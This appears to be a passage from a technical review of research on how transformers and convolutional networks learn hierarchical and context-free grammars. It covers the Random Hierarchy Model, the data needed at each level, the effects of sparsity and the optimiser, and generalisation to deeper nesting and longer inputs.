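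To predict token 8, the learner now needs only token 7, the symbol above tokens 5 and 6, and the symbol above tokens 1 to 4. Belief propagation computes the same two hidden symbols as it moves up the tree.

### The predicted learning curve

Each new level of hidden symbols should produce a sudden drop in loss. Without any context, the last token could be any of the 32, and the loss is ln 32, or 3.5 nats (the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms). Context rules out most of these candidates. Let N_l be the average number left when the learner uses l levels. For a large vocabulary,

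N_l ≈ 1 + f × N_(l−1), starting from N₀ = v

The 1 counts the correct token, which always fits, and the other term counts tokens that fit by chance. If the context leaves N possible parents for the last pair, the rules of those parents cover a fraction f × N/v of all pairs, so about f × N of the roughly v tokens fit by chance.

In the example, N falls from 32 to 9, then 3.25, then 1.8, so the predicted losses are about 2.2, 1.2 and 0.6 nats. These are slight overestimates, because the logarithm of an average is larger than the average of the logarithms. In a very deep tree, N would approach 1.33 and the predicted loss would approach 0.29 nats.

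Over many such steps, the loss approaches its final value as a power law. Each level takes m² = 64 times as much data as the last and leaves about a quarter as many surplus candidates. Since 4 is the cube root of 64, the loss above its final value eventually falls in proportion to P^(−1/3), so eight times as much data halves this excess. In general, the exponent is ln f / (2 ln m). The early steps reduce the excess by less than this law predicts. In the example, it shrinks by factors of 1.7, 2.1 and 2.9 at the first three levels, and the factor approaches 4 only in deeper trees.

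The loss of real language models also falls roughly as a power of the amount of training data, although some of their skills appear abruptly. The RHM shows that these two patterns are compatible, since a smooth overall trend can consist of many sudden steps. But the steps are sharp only because all the rules are equally likely and every tree has the same shape. In English, common and rare constructions would become learnable with different amounts of data, which would blur the steps.

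### How trained networks compared

Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on the example grammar and on one with m = 11, averaging over eight random grammars and initialisations. The loss fell in steps, which occurred near the predicted training-set sizes and losses. They describe the agreement as qualitative.

They also trained transformers that could read only part of the context. Each followed the same learning curve as the others at first, then levelled off at about the loss predicted for its context window. This supports the claim that more data helps because it lets the network use more distant tokens.

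Convolutional networks allowed more precise tests. These networks slide a small filter along the input and combine the symbols under it, and later layers do the same to the previous layer's output. Cagnetta and Wyart set the filter width and spacing to s, so each filter covered exactly one group of siblings. They varied m and divided each training-set size by the predicted P₁ or P₂. The curves for different values of m then lined up, which confirmed the predicted growth with m in the number of examples needed for the first two steps.

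To test whether the networks had found the hidden symbols, the researchers changed sentences in two ways. In one, they kept a hidden symbol but picked new rules for it and everything below it, which changed the tokens. In the other, they replaced the symbol itself. A network that represents the symbol should react only to the second change. The convolutional networks began to behave this way at about the predicted training-set sizes, starting with the lowest hidden symbols. This is stronger evidence than a linear probe would give, because it shows that the activations no longer depend on the exact tokens.

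The theory did not predict two features of the convolutional networks' learning curves. The data needed for the first step grew in proportion to context length, and the third step came earlier than P₃.

The formulas give the number of examples needed, not the training time. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) reports that in the related Random Language Model, the sparsity of the rules determines how quickly transformers learn.

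### Why convolutional networks needed less data

*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) attributes the early third step to weight sharing. A convolutional network uses the same filter at every position. If the filter learns from tokens 5 and 6 which pairs have the same parent, it also groups tokens 1 and 2 and tokens 3 and 4 correctly, because the same rules apply everywhere on a level. The network can then use the stronger correlations of their hidden symbols with token 8, without first detecting the faint correlations of the distant tokens themselves.

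For steps after the first, this reduces the requirement from v m^(2l−1)/(1 − f) to v m^(l+1)/(1 − f). With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, the predictions are:

| Step | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 21,800 | about 21,800 |
| 3 | about 1.4 million | about 175,000 |
| 4 | about 89 million | about 1.4 million |

The exponent of the power law doubles, from 1/3 to 2/3 in this example.

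Cagnetta and colleagues trained four-layer convolutional networks and transformers on four-level grammars, with new sentences at every step. For several values of v and m, the loss of each kind of network fell at about its predicted rate. The two kinds used different optimisers, so they also trained a transformer with the convolutional network's optimiser. It learned more slowly by a constant factor, but its loss followed the same power law as before.

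They then tested a network with the same connections as the convolutional one but separate weights at each position. It learned as fast as the convolutional network for two steps, then slowed and followed the transformer's curve up to a constant factor. The slowdown began exactly where weight sharing should start to matter, which is good evidence for the explanation.

A transformer also uses the same weight matrices at every position. But it has to learn which positions to combine, and learning to combine tokens 5 and 6 apparently doesn't teach it to combine tokens 1 and 2.

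The convolutional network had a large advantage because its filters matched the branching of the tree. Nobody could design such a filter for English, where phrases vary in length. The transformers were also simplified, with attention layers but without the usual fully connected networks between them. So the result doesn't suggest that convolutional networks would beat transformers on real text. Cagnetta and colleagues expect that trees of varying shape might suit attention better.

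### Other training objectives

The transformer's disadvantage also depends on the task. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, trained transformers to fill in tokens masked at random positions. The data these transformers needed to learn all the hidden symbols below the top grew as v m^(L+1), as it did for the convolutional networks, rather than as v m^(2L−1). This is probably because every part of the sentence sometimes has a masked token nearby, so a network can learn to group any pair from strong, short-range correlations.

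Even so, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, because the network is predicting tokens and the higher hidden symbols are far from any token. Korchinski and colleagues avoid this by making the learner predict its own hidden symbols. Once it has grouped the tokens into level-1 symbols, it predicts level-1 symbols from neighbouring pairs of level-1 symbols, uses those predictions to find the level-2 symbols, and so on. Only three rules separate a pair from its target at any level, so every level is as easy to learn as the lowest.

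The researchers proved that a clustering algorithm of this kind recovers every hidden symbol below the top from about v m³ sentences, apart from logarithmic factors. For v = 32 and m = 8, that is about 16,000 sentences at any depth. Filling in masked tokens would take about a million for a four-level grammar and over 500 million for a seven-level one. (These figures leave out constant factors.)

They found the same pattern in data2vec, an existing training method in which a network reads partly masked text and predicts the activations that a slowly updated copy of itself produces from the full text. On four-level grammars, the data it needed grew roughly as m^2.8, close to the predicted m³. For transformers of the same size trained to predict masked tokens, the data needed grew as m⁵, as expected.

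According to Korchinski and colleagues, the largest language models learn from over 100,000 times as much data as children do. In their grammars, the training objective alone can make a learner need far more data than finding the structure requires. It is unknown whether this explains any of the gap between models and children. They propose comparing data2vec with next-token prediction at different amounts of data, which would be a useful first test.

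### When tree shapes vary

In the RHM, tokens 5 and 6 have the same parent in every sentence, so a network doesn't have to infer where phrases begin and end. Parley and colleagues removed this simplification. In their grammars, each hidden symbol has m₂ rules that produce two symbols and m₃ rules that produce three. As in Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars, a string abc may be a single phrase, or a phrase ab followed by the start of another, so the learner has to parse the sentence.

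They returned to classification. The learner sees sentences labelled with the symbol at the top of the tree and has to predict this label for new sentences. Their algorithm finds the rules one level at a time, from the bottom up:

1. It measures the correlation between the label and every pair or triple of adjacent tokens, averaged over all positions in the sentence.
2. It keeps the pairs with strong correlations. Pairs that only happen to be adjacent have much weaker ones.
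3. It groups the remaining pairs by their correlations with the label, as in the RHM. Each group stands for one hidden symbol.
4. It corrects the correlations of each triple by subtracting the part due to the pairs inside it. If what remains is strong and matches one of the groups, the triple becomes a rule for that group's symbol.
5. It applies the new rules to every stretch of the sentence, notes which hidden symbols could have produced it, and repeats the process with those symbols in place of tokens.

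Some of the symbols in the last step are false matches, but the algorithm doesn't have to remove them straight away. Parley and colleagues proved that the effect of false matches on the correlations becomes negligible as the vocabulary grows, so the algorithm finds the right rules if it is given the exact correlations.

With a finite sample, the correlations again have to exceed the sampling error. If p₂ is the probability that a symbol uses a two-way rule, the number of examples needed is, up to a constant factor,

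P* ≈ (2/p₂²)^(L−1) × v × m₃ × m₂^(L−1)

Three-way rules produce weaker correlations than two-way rules because there are many more of them. The learner therefore gets its clearest information about the lowest three-way rules from branches where all the higher rules are two-way. These branches become rarer as the tree gets deeper, and the first factor accounts for this.

With v = 16, m₂ = 4, m₃ = 64 and equal chances of two-way and three-way rules, the formula gives about 33,000 examples for two levels and about a million for three. The three-level grammar has about 5 × 10²⁴ ways to generate a sentence using three-way rules alone, so counting sentences would be infeasible.

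Parley and colleagues conjectured that deep networks need as much data as the algorithm. They tested this by training networks on grammars with different vocabulary sizes and dividing the number of examples by P*. For convolutional networks, the curves for different vocabulary sizes lined up at low, medium and high ambiguity. In the most ambiguous grammars, where a sentence can have several possible labels, the loss levelled off at the entropy floor.

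Transformers also followed the predicted growth, as did a special convolutional network with separate filters for two-way and three-way rules. With three levels, the special network needed far fewer examples than the transformer, and the ordinary convolutional network fell between them. So on this task, building the tree's branching into the network reduced the number of examples needed by a large factor but didn't change how that number grew with the vocabulary.

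The evidence for transformers is weaker than the evidence for convolutional networks. The transformers were trained only on grammars that allowed a fraction 1/v of possible pairs and triples, so accidental matches were rare and there was little ambiguity. The tests also measured how the number of examples needed grows, and any method that depends on the same correlations might show the same growth, so the tests don't show that the networks carry out the five steps above.

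### What remains unproved

The papers by Cagnetta and Wyart and by Parley and colleagues show that the correlations contain enough information to find the hidden symbols, describe a procedure that uses this information, and find that trained networks need about as much data as the procedure does. They do not prove that gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, finds the symbols this way.

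Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) closed part of this gap in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* by proving that a convolutional network can learn to classify RHM sentences from roughly m^L examples. Training starts with the lowest layer, which learns to predict the label from the first s tokens alone. Strings with the same parent give the same label probabilities, so the layer's outputs for them are close together after training, and the next layer can treat them as one symbol.

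The proof requires a network whose filters match the tree and whose layers are trained one at a time, whereas ordinary training adjusts all the layers together. It also relies on labels for the top symbol, which a language model is never given. Parley notes that nobody has extended the proof to trees of varying shape. For those trees, the number of examples needed to predict a token rather than the label is also unknown.

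All of these results depend on rules that leave correlations the learner can find. Random rules almost always do, but an adversary could choose rules without them. Suppose symbol A produces 00 or 11, symbol B produces 01 or 10, and the same pattern repeats at every level. The label then depends on whether the number of 1s in the sentence is even or odd. If even one token is missing, the rest give no information about the label. No pair of tokens correlates with the label, so the learner has no basis for grouping 00 with 11. Parley and colleagues write that fine-tuning the rules to remove the relevant correlations makes learning "virtually impossible" for long inputs.

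The theory therefore covers typical random grammars, not all context-free grammars. It can apply to English only if correlations in English text also fade gradually with distance, which Cagnetta and Wyart checked in Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles.

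## The order in which a grammar is learned

In Cagnetta and Wyart's experiments with the Random Hierarchy Model, transformers learned a grammar roughly level by level, from nearby tokens to distant ones. But Schulz and colleagues found that small transformers improved on all parts of a grammar together.

### Adding up the loss over subgrammars

A subgrammar is part of a grammar that is itself a grammar. An inner subgrammar consists of all the rules reachable from one hidden symbol. In the English grammar from the first section, the inner subgrammar for noun phrases also includes the rules for prepositional phrases and generates strings like "stars with ears". An outer subgrammar keeps the start symbol but drops some rules, which leaves a simpler version of the language. Without the two rules that introduce prepositional phrases, the English grammar generates only sentences like "astronomers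 saw stars".

Schulz and colleagues proved that a model's KL divergence from a grammar is the sum of the contributions from each inner subgrammar directly below the start symbol, plus a contribution from any fixed tokens between them. This is because a model's log-probability for a sentence is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens, which we can group by the subgrammar that produced each token. Suppose every sentence is an arithmetic expression followed by a string of x's. If the total divergence is 0.5 and the expression contributes 0.3, the x's contribute 0.2. We can split each contribution the same way until we reach subgrammars that contain no smaller ones.

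Each share is an average over the contexts in which the subgrammar can appear, because a model may predict the same phrase well in one place and badly in another. If the model's predictions inside a subgrammar don't depend on what came before it, the share is the divergence on that subgrammar multiplied by how often it occurs.

Under the same assumption, recursion multiplies errors. Consider this grammar, in which the brackets and "and" are tokens:

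S → x (probability p)
S → (S and S) (probability 1 − p)

Suppose the model's only mistake is to misjudge the chance that an S begins with x, and that this adds an amount C to the divergence for every S. If K is the expected total for a sentence, then K = C + 2(1 − p)K, because each S produces 2(1 − p) new ones on average. This gives

K = C / (2p − 1)

The factor 1/(2p − 1) is 2 at p = 0.75 and 10 at p = 0.55, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0.5. When Schulz and colleagues trained a small transformer on this grammar with different values of p, its KL divergence grew roughly as this factor does.

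This is the divergence per sentence, and sentences also get longer as p falls. Their expected length is (3 − 2p)/(2p − 1), which is 3 tokens at p = 0.75 and 19 at p = 0.55. The divergence per token therefore falls slightly, from 0.67C to 0.53C. More recursion makes it harder to get a whole sentence right, but it doesn't necessarily make each token harder to predict.

### Learning the parts in parallel

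In one of Schulz and colleagues' grammars, every sentence has three parts: a string like *aacbb*, an arithmetic expression and a run of x's. In another, each sentence has only one of these parts. A third has several nested levels. Schulz and colleagues trained tiny transformers, with one to four layers and vectors of 6 to 32 numbers, and in every case the divergences on the different subgrammars fell at the same time. They contrast this with children, who master simple structures first.

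The theorem permits the subgrammars to be learned in parallel but doesn't guarantee it. If three subgrammars each contribute 1 to the divergence, the total falls from 3 to 2 whether the network learns one of them perfectly or reduces each contribution by a third. The gradient, which sets the direction of each training update, is also a sum over subgrammars, so every update includes a contribution from each. This favours parallel learning, but the subgrammars share the network's weights, so an update that helps with one could make another worse.

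Schulz and colleagues proved that gradient descent learns the subgrammars in parallel if updates for one never make the others worse. They believe that their networks meet this condition, because even a tiny transformer is large compared with these grammars, but they haven't tested this belief. Even if the condition holds, one subgrammar could take a thousand times as long to learn as another.

### Training on a subgrammar first

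Researchers can also impose an order by training a network on a simple part of the grammar first. Schulz and colleagues compared networks trained only on the full grammar with networks that spent their first epochs (passes through the training data) on one subgrammar. They trained 30 networks of each kind, from different random seeds, for the same total number of epochs.

Two-layer networks reached a lower final loss when they trained on a subgrammar first, even though they spent less time on the full grammar. The benefit faded in four-layer networks, which reached lower losses with either kind of training. Networks retained the subgrammar whether it came at the beginning, middle or end of the full sentences. Too much early training on the subgrammar could reduce the benefit.

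The early training also made networks from different seeds more alike. Schulz and colleagues measured this with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two networks arrange the same tokens relative to one another. The score ignores rotations of the vectors and runs from 0 to 1. The table gives average similarities on sentences from a grammar for simplified Python code.

| Network and early training | Attention, full grammar only | Attention, subgrammar first | Fully connected, full grammar only | Fully connected, subgrammar first |
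|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 10 epochs | 0.258 | 0.281 | 0.535 | 0.534 |
| 2 layers, 20 epochs | 0.249 | 0.303 | 0.535 | 0.511 |
| 4 layers, 10 epochs | 0.249 | 0.323 | 0.469 | 0.491 |

The similarity rose mainly in the attention layers, and even there the networks remained far from identical. It rose most in the four-layer networks, whose final loss improved little or not at all, so more similar representations don't necessarily produce better predictions.

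Among the best quarter of the two-layer networks, those that started with the subgrammar had attention layers that gave more similar vectors to sentences made up only of the subgrammar. The same was true for sentences that didn't contain the subgrammar at all. This suggests that these networks kept a distinction they had learned early on.

### From short correlations to long ones

Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that masked models learn in a clear order. Each sentence has 16 tokens and comes from a four-level tree that uses the same four symbols throughout. Each training example hides one token at a random position.

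To follow the network's progress, they used belief propagation to build a series of predictors that each ignore the tree's structure above a certain level. The simplest treats the tokens as linked only weakly, through the symbol at the top of the tree. The next adds the links within pairs of neighbouring tokens, and the others extend this to blocks of four and eight tokens and finally to the whole sentence. During training, the network's probabilities matched each predictor in turn, from the simplest to the most complete.

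Networks trained to identify the top symbol followed a similar course. Early in training, they improved even on test sentences from which the researchers had removed the long-range links. Later, their accuracy on these sentences fell to the level of belief propagation that wrongly assumed the links were still there. The networks had started to rely on long-range structure, so they made more errors when it was missing.

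Unlike the Random Hierarchy Model, this grammar has rules with unequal probabilities, and its correlations don't fall in distinct steps with distance. The network still learned in stages, so stagewise learning doesn't require equally likely rules. But every tree in these experiments had the same shape, and the main results come from a single random grammar.

### The Random Language Model

DeGiuli (2018) introduced the Random Language Model to study typical grammars with the methods of statistical physics. Each of its N hidden symbols can expand into any of the N² ordered pairs of symbols, and each of these rules gets a random weight whose logarithm follows a normal distribution. One parameter, which acts like a temperature, sets how widely the weights vary, and therefore how strongly the grammar favours some rules over others. At high temperature, all the rules are about equally likely, so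 knowing a symbol gives almost no information about its children, and the sentences look like noise. At low temperature, a few rules have nearly all the probability.

In simulations of about 7,200 languages, DeGiuli found that the entropy of the hidden symbols stayed near its maximum until the temperature fell below a certain point, then dropped. DeGiuli interpreted this as a phase transition, a sudden change like water freezing. Nakaishi and Hukushima (2021) disagreed in *Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model*, showing that DeGiuli's measure of order could change suddenly only if the frequencies of the symbols did. They then proved that with any finite number of symbols, these frequencies vary smoothly with temperature in trees that never stop branching. Their simulations gave the same result for trees that do stop.

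Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt (2026), in *Phase structure of the Random Language Model*, instead let the number of symbols grow towards infinity while the temperature falls towards zero, keeping x = temperature × log N fixed. They found three transitions in this limit:

| Value of x | What changes as x falls below it |
|---|---|
| 1 | The two children of a symbol become correlated |
| 1/2 | Some symbols become more common than others |
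| 1/8 | Each symbol comes to rely on a few rules, and the entropy per symbol stops growing with N |

Grammars approach this limit so slowly that the changes look gradual at any practical size. Nakaishi and Hukushima's conclusion therefore still holds for the grammars researchers use in experiments.

### Dense and sparse grammars

Edgar Hernandez Moreno and Francesco Cagnetta used this model to test how sparsity affects learning in *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*. Their sparsity parameter β satisfies x = 1/(2β²), so the transition at x = 1/8 corresponds to β = 2. The number of rules that matter for each symbol grows with the vocabulary size V in a dense grammar (β below 2), but stays small for any V in a sparse one (β above 2).

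Each of their sentences has four tokens. The top symbol produces two hidden symbols, and each of those produces two tokens. A two-layer transformer learns to predict the last token from the other three, and it sees new sentences at every training step. For reference, the researchers calculated the lowest possible loss for a predictor that sees only the third token, which has the same parent as the fourth, and for one that sees all three.

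On dense grammars, the loss fell to the first value and stayed there for a long time before falling to the second, while on sparse grammars it fell straight to the second. The researchers measured how the time to reach the halfway point of each drop grew with V, averaging over eight random grammars.

| Grammar | First drop | Second drop |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (β = 1.2) | V^1.00 | V^3.04 |
| Borderline (β = 2) | V^0.73 | V^2.06 |
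| Sparse (β = 6) | V^0.44, for a single drop to the lowest loss | none |

With four times as many symbols, a dense grammar takes about 4 times as long to reach the first halfway point and 64 times as long to reach the second. For a sparse grammar, the time roughly doubles. These multiples come from approximate scaling exponents. For the dense grammar, the exponent for the second halfway point is about 3, with an uncertainty of 0.34. The exponent for the first rises from about 1 to 1.45 if we measure the time to complete 90% of the drop instead of half. The borderline runs used a smaller network.

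The plateau means that the network has more to work out, not simply that the first two tokens matter less in dense grammars than in sparse ones. In a paired comparison, one-layer transformers did as well as two-layer ones on sparse grammars but never reached the lowest loss on borderline grammars. The researchers suggest that a network needs the second layer to combine the two hidden symbols.

### Why the optimiser matters

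Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta trace the growth rates of V and √V to Adam, a widely used optimiser for transformers. They studied a simpler task, predicting the second of two tokens, with a model that is a table with one score for each possible pair.

Plain gradient descent changes each score in proportion to its average gradient, which we can call the signal. Adam also divides by the typical size of the gradient, which is mostly noise when batches are small. The number of steps is then proportional to

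distance the score has to move × noise / signal

In a sparse grammar, the scores for a given first token change only when a sentence begins with that token. This happens about once in V sentences, so the signal is proportional to 1/V. The noise is a standard deviation, so it is proportional to 1/√V. Dividing noise by signal gives √V, and the distance adds only a factor of log V.

In a dense grammar, each pair has a probability of about 1/V², so the noise is about 1/V. If C is the typical correlation between the two tokens, the signal is about C and the score has to move by about V²C. The number of steps is therefore proportional to V²C × (1/V) / C = V. C cancels out, so every dense grammar has the same exponent. Plain gradient descent doesn't divide by the noise, so the same calculation gives a number of steps proportional to V for sparse grammars and V² for dense ones.

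Transformers trained on two-token sentences followed these growth rates, so the difference between V and √V doesn't come from the hierarchy. For sparse grammars, the derivation requires batches of no more than about V sentences, but the transformers on the four-token task used batches of 128 with vocabularies of at most 64. The table of scores behaved as predicted with batches of two, but the argument is only a rough guide for transformers. It also doesn't explain the V³ growth of the second stage, which may depend on when distant correlations emerge from sampling noise, as in the Random Hierarchy Model.

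### Sudden gains and percolation

Stages can also appear when a network has to learn both a grammar and which words go together. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, used a PCFG to generate sequences of parts of speech, then filled in the words under restrictions such as that a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language has 900 nouns and 18,000 properties in ten classes, and each noun goes with a random 15% of the properties in its class. Lubana and colleagues call this language context-sensitive, but because the vocabulary is finite, a much larger context-free grammar could probably impose the same restrictions.

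Researchers trained a GPT-style network on new sentences at every step. In 80% of the examples it generated a sentence freely, and in the rest it either unscrambled a sentence or wrote one that included given words. It learned the grammar within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and its scores on unscrambling and on writing with given words jumped soon afterwards.

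The network took longer to learn descriptions such as "the fire was large". Its accuracy at matching nouns with descriptions stayed just above 10%, about what it would get by choosing a class at random. After roughly 10,000 steps, accuracy began to climb steadily, reaching 30–35%. Lubana and colleagues estimate that a network that only remembered the pairs it had seen would reach 20% at best, so this one must have been generalising to new pairs.

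They explain the change with percolation theory, which studies when scattered links join into one large network. Here, a noun and a property are linked if they occur together in training. If "man" is linked to "tall" and "stoic", and "lawyer" only to "tall", a learner can infer that a lawyer can be stoic too. With few links, most words belong to small separate clusters and such inferences rarely work. Once the number of links passes about √(nouns × properties), a single cluster connects a large share of the words. For a class with 90 nouns and 1,800 properties, this takes only about 400 of the 162,000 possible links.

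The theory predicts that, with the number of nouns fixed, the transition time grows as the square root of the number of properties. When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of properties, the accuracy curves for descriptions lined up as predicted. For unscrambling descriptive sentences, however, the transition time grew as the 3/2 power, and the exponent rose to nearly 2 when they doubled the number of nouns. They have no explanation for this.

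The square root is only moderate evidence for percolation. The network had almost certainly seen enough different pairs to pass the threshold well before step 10,000, so it must need many examples of a pair before the link counts. Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta's argument about Adam also gives a square root when each word becomes rarer as the vocabulary grows. If Lubana and colleagues used Adam, that could explain some of the delay without any change in how the words are connected.

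### Can both findings be right?

No experiment has compared the two kinds of grammar with the same task and measurements, so any explanation of the conflict is an inference. Schulz and colleagues point out that Cagnetta and Wyart's networks predicted only the last token and that their grammars had no recursion. But networks also learned in stages when Garnier-Brun and colleagues masked tokens at random positions and when Lubana and colleagues trained a network to predict every next token. Predicting every token may still make the stages harder to see, because the loss averages over positions with different amounts of context.

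Sparsity fits the results better. Most hidden symbols in Schulz and colleagues' grammars have only a few rules, and Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta's sparse grammars show no plateau. But the number of rules can't fully explain the results. In Garnier-Brun and colleagues' grammar, four parent symbols share 16 possible pairs of children, so each has at most four rules on average, and the network still learned in stages. The important factor may be how strongly one token predicts the next, which depends on vocabulary size as well as the number of rules.

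Grammar size could also matter. In dense grammars, the ratio between the times of the two drops grows as the square of the number of symbols, so it would be 144 times smaller with 4 symbols than with 48. In a small grammar, the stages could be close enough to look simultaneous. Garnier-Brun and colleagues detected stages with only four symbols, but they compared the network with a separate predictor for each level, which can reveal stages that aren't visible in a loss curve.

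Another likely reason is that Schulz and colleagues' grammars often use special tokens to mark where a subgrammar begins and ends. Their nested grammar has different markers for different levels, so much of the structure appears directly in the input. In the Random Hierarchy Model and the Random Language Model, the network has to infer the hidden symbols from correlations.

The studies also measure different things. Schulz and colleagues measure the loss separately for each part of the sentence, while the studies that found stages measure how much of the context the network uses. Suppose a network learns to predict every token of a dense four-token grammar. In the first stage, it learns to predict the second token from the first and the fourth from the third. The loss on both halves of the sentence falls together, even though the network hasn't yet learned how the halves are related. Schulz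 and colleagues' method would show parallel learning, and Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta's would show the first of two stages.

A direct test would be to remove the markers from Schulz and colleagues' nested grammar, train a network to predict every token, and compare its predictions during training with those of predictors that use only the grammar's lower levels. If the network's predictions matched those of each predictor in turn while its loss on all the subgrammars fell together, both findings would be right.

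## Sentences unlike the training data: deeper nesting and competing rules

A network's loss can come very close to the entropy floor before the network has fully learned the grammar's rules. The loss is an average over sentences from the grammar, and most of them have shallow nesting, so mistakes on deeply nested ones hardly affect it. Researchers find out which rule a network has learned by testing it on sentences that are deeper or longer than those in training, or on sentences where two rules that both fit the training data give different answers.

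### Failures that the loss doesn't reveal

Schulz and colleagues trained a small transformer on a grammar of nested brackets. Each pair contains either another pair, with probability 0.8, or the letter *a*, with probability 0.2. So after an opening bracket, the probabilities of another opening bracket and of *a* are the same however many brackets are already open.

Only about 1 in 70,000 opening brackets is more than 50 levels deep. If a model predicted perfectly down to that level and gave both options a probability of 0.5 at deeper levels, its average loss after an opening bracket would exceed the floor of 0.50 by less than 0.000003, too little to notice in a learning curve.

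The researchers compared the model's next-token probabilities with the true ones in two kinds of context. One kind grew by repeating the shallow group "(a)", and the other by adding opening brackets. The true probabilities were the same throughout. The model's error stayed low as the shallow contexts grew but rose with depth. Putting other text before the deep brackets, even text that broke the grammar's rules, made almost no difference, and the error still reached about 0.16 at depth 200.

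The rarity of deep strings can't fully explain the model's errors on them. Under this grammar, 66 copies of "(a)" in a row are far less likely than 200 opening brackets, yet the model handled long shallow contexts. The model also didn't need to track how many brackets were open, since using only the last token would have produced no errors on the deep contexts. It had apparently learned to base its predictions partly on context that the grammar makes irrelevant. Schulz and colleagues conjecture that some choice of weights would let even a two-layer transformer model this grammar correctly to a great depth, but that gradient descent doesn't find those weights.

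### Separating depth from length

Deeper sentences are usually longer too. To separate the effects of depth and length, *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2025) trained GPT-2 networks to evaluate true-or-false formulas with at most five operators, then tested them on formulas with up to 14. On formulas with ten operators, accuracy was 80% at depth 4 and 51% at depth 7 (guessing would score 50%). On average, accuracy correlated at −0.92 with depth and only −0.21 with length.

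The second correlation understates the effect of length because a correlation captures little of a sudden drop. At depth 4, accuracy fell just beyond the training range, from 100% with five operators to 66% with eight, and then fluctuated.

He argues that each transformer layer can resolve only one level of nesting, so the number of layers limits how deep the nesting can go. The correct answer did appear in later layers for deeper formulas, which supports this. But networks with four and eight layers differed by no more than one percentage point at any depth up to 10. The eight-layer networks should have done better if the number of layers were the main limit, so the problem probably lies in what the networks learned from shallow examples.

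The choice of training examples can matter a great deal. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) describes a model that learned to recognise arithmetic expressions of length 12 or less and then made no errors at length 1,000. It did not handle deep nesting until expressions with two to four levels made up about 30% of its training data. It could then handle purely nested expressions ten levels deep, but it did somewhat worse on long expressions.

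### Longer inputs and Chomsky's hierarchy

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022), the largest early study of longer inputs, compared 20,910 networks on 15 tasks. The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to 40 tokens and tested them on inputs of 41 to 500. They classed each task by the simplest kind of machine that can solve it. A finite-state machine can check whether a string contains an even number of *b*'s. Reversing a string requires a stack, a memory in which only the most recent entry is accessible, as context-free languages do. Copying a string twice is a context-sensitive task, which needs a tape that the machine can read and write at any position.

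Some of the recurrent networks had a stack or a tape built in. The table shows how many tasks each type of network solved. Delétang and colleagues counted a task as solved if the best of ten runs averaged at least 90% accuracy on the longer inputs.

| Network | Finite-state (4 tasks) | Context-free (4 tasks) | Context-sensitive (7 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0 | 1 |
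| Recurrent with stack | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Recurrent with tape | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The recurrent networks roughly followed the hierarchy, but the transformers did not. The transformers solved two tasks. One was sorting, where the order of the input doesn't matter, and the other required only comparing the first and last tokens.

Delétang and colleagues suspected that the transformers failed on longer inputs because of their position encodings. Longer inputs contain positions that the network never saw in training, and its internal vectors for 150-token inputs looked completely different from those for 40-token inputs. The networks also had to answer without feeding their output back in, so they couldn't work through a problem in steps as a chatbot can. Delétang and colleagues note that a failure in their experiments doesn't prove that no weights could solve the task.

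*Evaluating Transformer's Ability to Learn Mildly Context-Sensitive Languages* (Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2023) reports results within the training range separately from results beyond it. Mildly context-sensitive grammars are slightly more powerful than context-free ones. They can generate the crossing pattern of Swiss German, and computers can still parse them efficiently. The paper compares this crossing pattern, aⁿbᵐcⁿdᵐ, with the nested pattern aⁿbᵐcᵐdⁿ, which is context-free. After each token, the network had to predict all the tokens that could come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right. In the longer tests, at least one of n and m was in the range shown.

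| Pattern and network | 1–50 (training range) | 51–100 | 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nested, transformer with position encodings | 99.8% | 6.5% | 0% |
| Nested, transformer without them | 100% | 98.0% | 23.0% |
| Nested, LSTM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Crossing, transformer with position encodings | 100% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Crossing, transformer without them | 100% | 92.3% | 27.0% |
| Crossing, LSTM | 100% | 99.2% | 81.3% |

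Transformers learned both patterns almost perfectly within the training range. Removing the position encodings improved their performance on longer strings a lot, which supports Delétang and colleagues' suspicion. Without these encodings, a next-token transformer can still get some information about order, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. Transformers found the crossing pattern barely harder than the nested one, so their failures on longer strings had little to do with the boundary between context-free and more powerful grammars.

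The same failure can begin just past the training range. In another test, Wang and Steinert-Threlkeld trained networks to recognise a string followed by an exact copy of itself. The transformers were right 99.5% of the time on strings of up to 11 letters but only 51% on strings of 12, about the same as guessing. LSTMs scored 97% on the shorter strings and 96% on the longer ones.

### Large language models on deep problems

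Schulz and colleagues also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Instant long arithmetic problems. It solved all five that were sums of 50 shallow expressions, but only two of the five that were single expressions with up to seven levels of brackets. GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons at length before answering, solved them all, though it may have used a calculator or a program.

Ten problems are too few to establish a difference. If both kinds were equally hard and the model solved seven of the ten, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in six. The deep problems may also have involved harder arithmetic. The exact answer is 892410719/448320600 for the published deep example and 707449/1260 for the shallow one. Newer models have replaced both versions of GPT-5.1.

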